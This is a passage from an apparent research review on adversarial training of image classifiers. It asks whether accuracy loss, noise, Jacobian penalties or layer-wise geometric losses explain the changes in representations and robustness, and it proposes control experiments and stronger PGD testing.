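Some of the changes may have little to do with attacks, because adversarially trained networks also differ from others in ways that could each alter a representation. They are usually less accurate on clean images, have seen perturbed data, and have in effect been regularised more strongly, meaning that training pushed them harder towards simpler functions.

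Lower accuracy probably explains changes in some measures better than others. Dapello and colleagues' capacity measurements suggest that it may account for much of the difference in class separability at the last layer, but it explains straightness poorly. Toosi and Issa's adversarially trained network with a Euclidean budget was more accurate than their network with a maximum-norm budget of 8, yet its paths were straighter. Lower accuracy also does not produce robustness, as Roth and colleagues showed with a penalty on individual weight matrices.

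Noise is harder to separate from adversarial training because the two have related effects. Terzi and colleagues describe how strongly the distribution of a representation responds to small input changes by a matrix S with largest eigenvalue λ₁. For perturbations of length ε in n dimensions, the response is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1 \;\;\text{in the worst case},\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr} S}{n}\;\;\text{for random noise}.$$

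Adversarial training penalises a network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, while training on noise penalises its average sensitivity over all directions. Training on noise should therefore have similar effects but need much larger perturbations, which damage accuracy. Toosi and Issa's noise-trained networks are consistent with this, since they straightened videos but classified poorly.

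Ordinary weight regularisation does not seem to be the cause, at least for small budgets. When Terzi and colleagues trained networks from the same random seed with different Euclidean budgets, the overall size of the weights fell only for budgets above 1. A penalty on the Jacobian is a stronger candidate, since in Roth and colleagues' experiments it reproduced both the robustness and the local linearity of adversarial training. Terzi and colleagues found that the information stored in the weights fell as the budget grew, and they argue from this that a network can also become robust without a smaller Jacobian. They infer this from their theory, whereas Roth and colleagues measured the Jacobian and found that it shrank greatly.

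For a full set of controls, researchers would need to train networks of the same architecture in four ways: on adversarial examples, on noise, with a Jacobian penalty, and on clean data but stopped early enough to match the others' accuracy. They would then compare separability, straightness and sensitivity at every layer. Roth and colleagues used the penalty and Toosi and Issa used noise, so each study covers part of this design.

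Stopping training early has side effects, but there are other ways to match accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduces it when they are plentiful. At some amount of data in between, standard and adversarially trained networks should be equally accurate after full training. Language encoders also allow a comparison at similar accuracy, since adversarial training hardly changes their clean accuracy. If their representations still change in the same way as those of image classifiers, lower accuracy cannot be the reason.

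### Training each layer for its geometry

Another way to test the explanations is to shape the representations directly, without adversarial examples, and see whether robustness follows. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained a network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting on the next. The loss for a layer was

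$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right| + \beta\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Here d_F measures the squared distances between examples of different classes, and d_B measures those between examples of the same class. L_CE is the classification loss of a fixed random linear classifier attached to the layer, and β is the weight on this loss. The target ratio α is slightly above 1.

The experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Their accuracy on clean data was similar to a conventionally trained network's. Under both the fast gradient sign method and random noise, accuracy fell more slowly in deeper layers, and the conventionally trained network was not robust.

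This suggests that constraining each layer can produce robustness that grows with depth, whereas constraining only the output does not determine where in the network robustness develops. It also suggests that robustness does not always require perturbed training data. Ren and colleagues describe their method as making classes compact and well separated, whereas adversarially trained networks keep images within a class more distinct and bring related classes closer together. The two methods may therefore produce robustness in different ways.

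The description "compact" can also mislead. In a two-class test, α was 1.1, so the target for the average squared distance between classes was only 10% larger than the average within them. The loss penalises ratios above the target as well as below it, which discourages a layer from separating the classes too far. This fits Frosst and colleagues' finding that rewarding some entanglement in hidden layers improved accuracy on new images.

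An earlier study raises doubts about whether the geometric term causes the pattern over depth. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained each layer using only the error of its own random classifier, with no term for distances. Deeper layers were again more robust to random noise, and their variance was concentrated in fewer directions. Under the sign method, accuracy no longer varied steadily with this concentration. Jiang and colleagues added perturbations of the same size directly to each layer's input, so deeper layers could also look more robust because their activations are larger.

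Ren and colleagues' main tests avoid that problem by perturbing the image itself, but they use a single-step attack, which can fail on a network that isn't robust if its gradients are hidden. Training a copy of their network layer by layer without the geometric term would show what that term contributes, and testing both networks with PGD would show whether the robustness is real.
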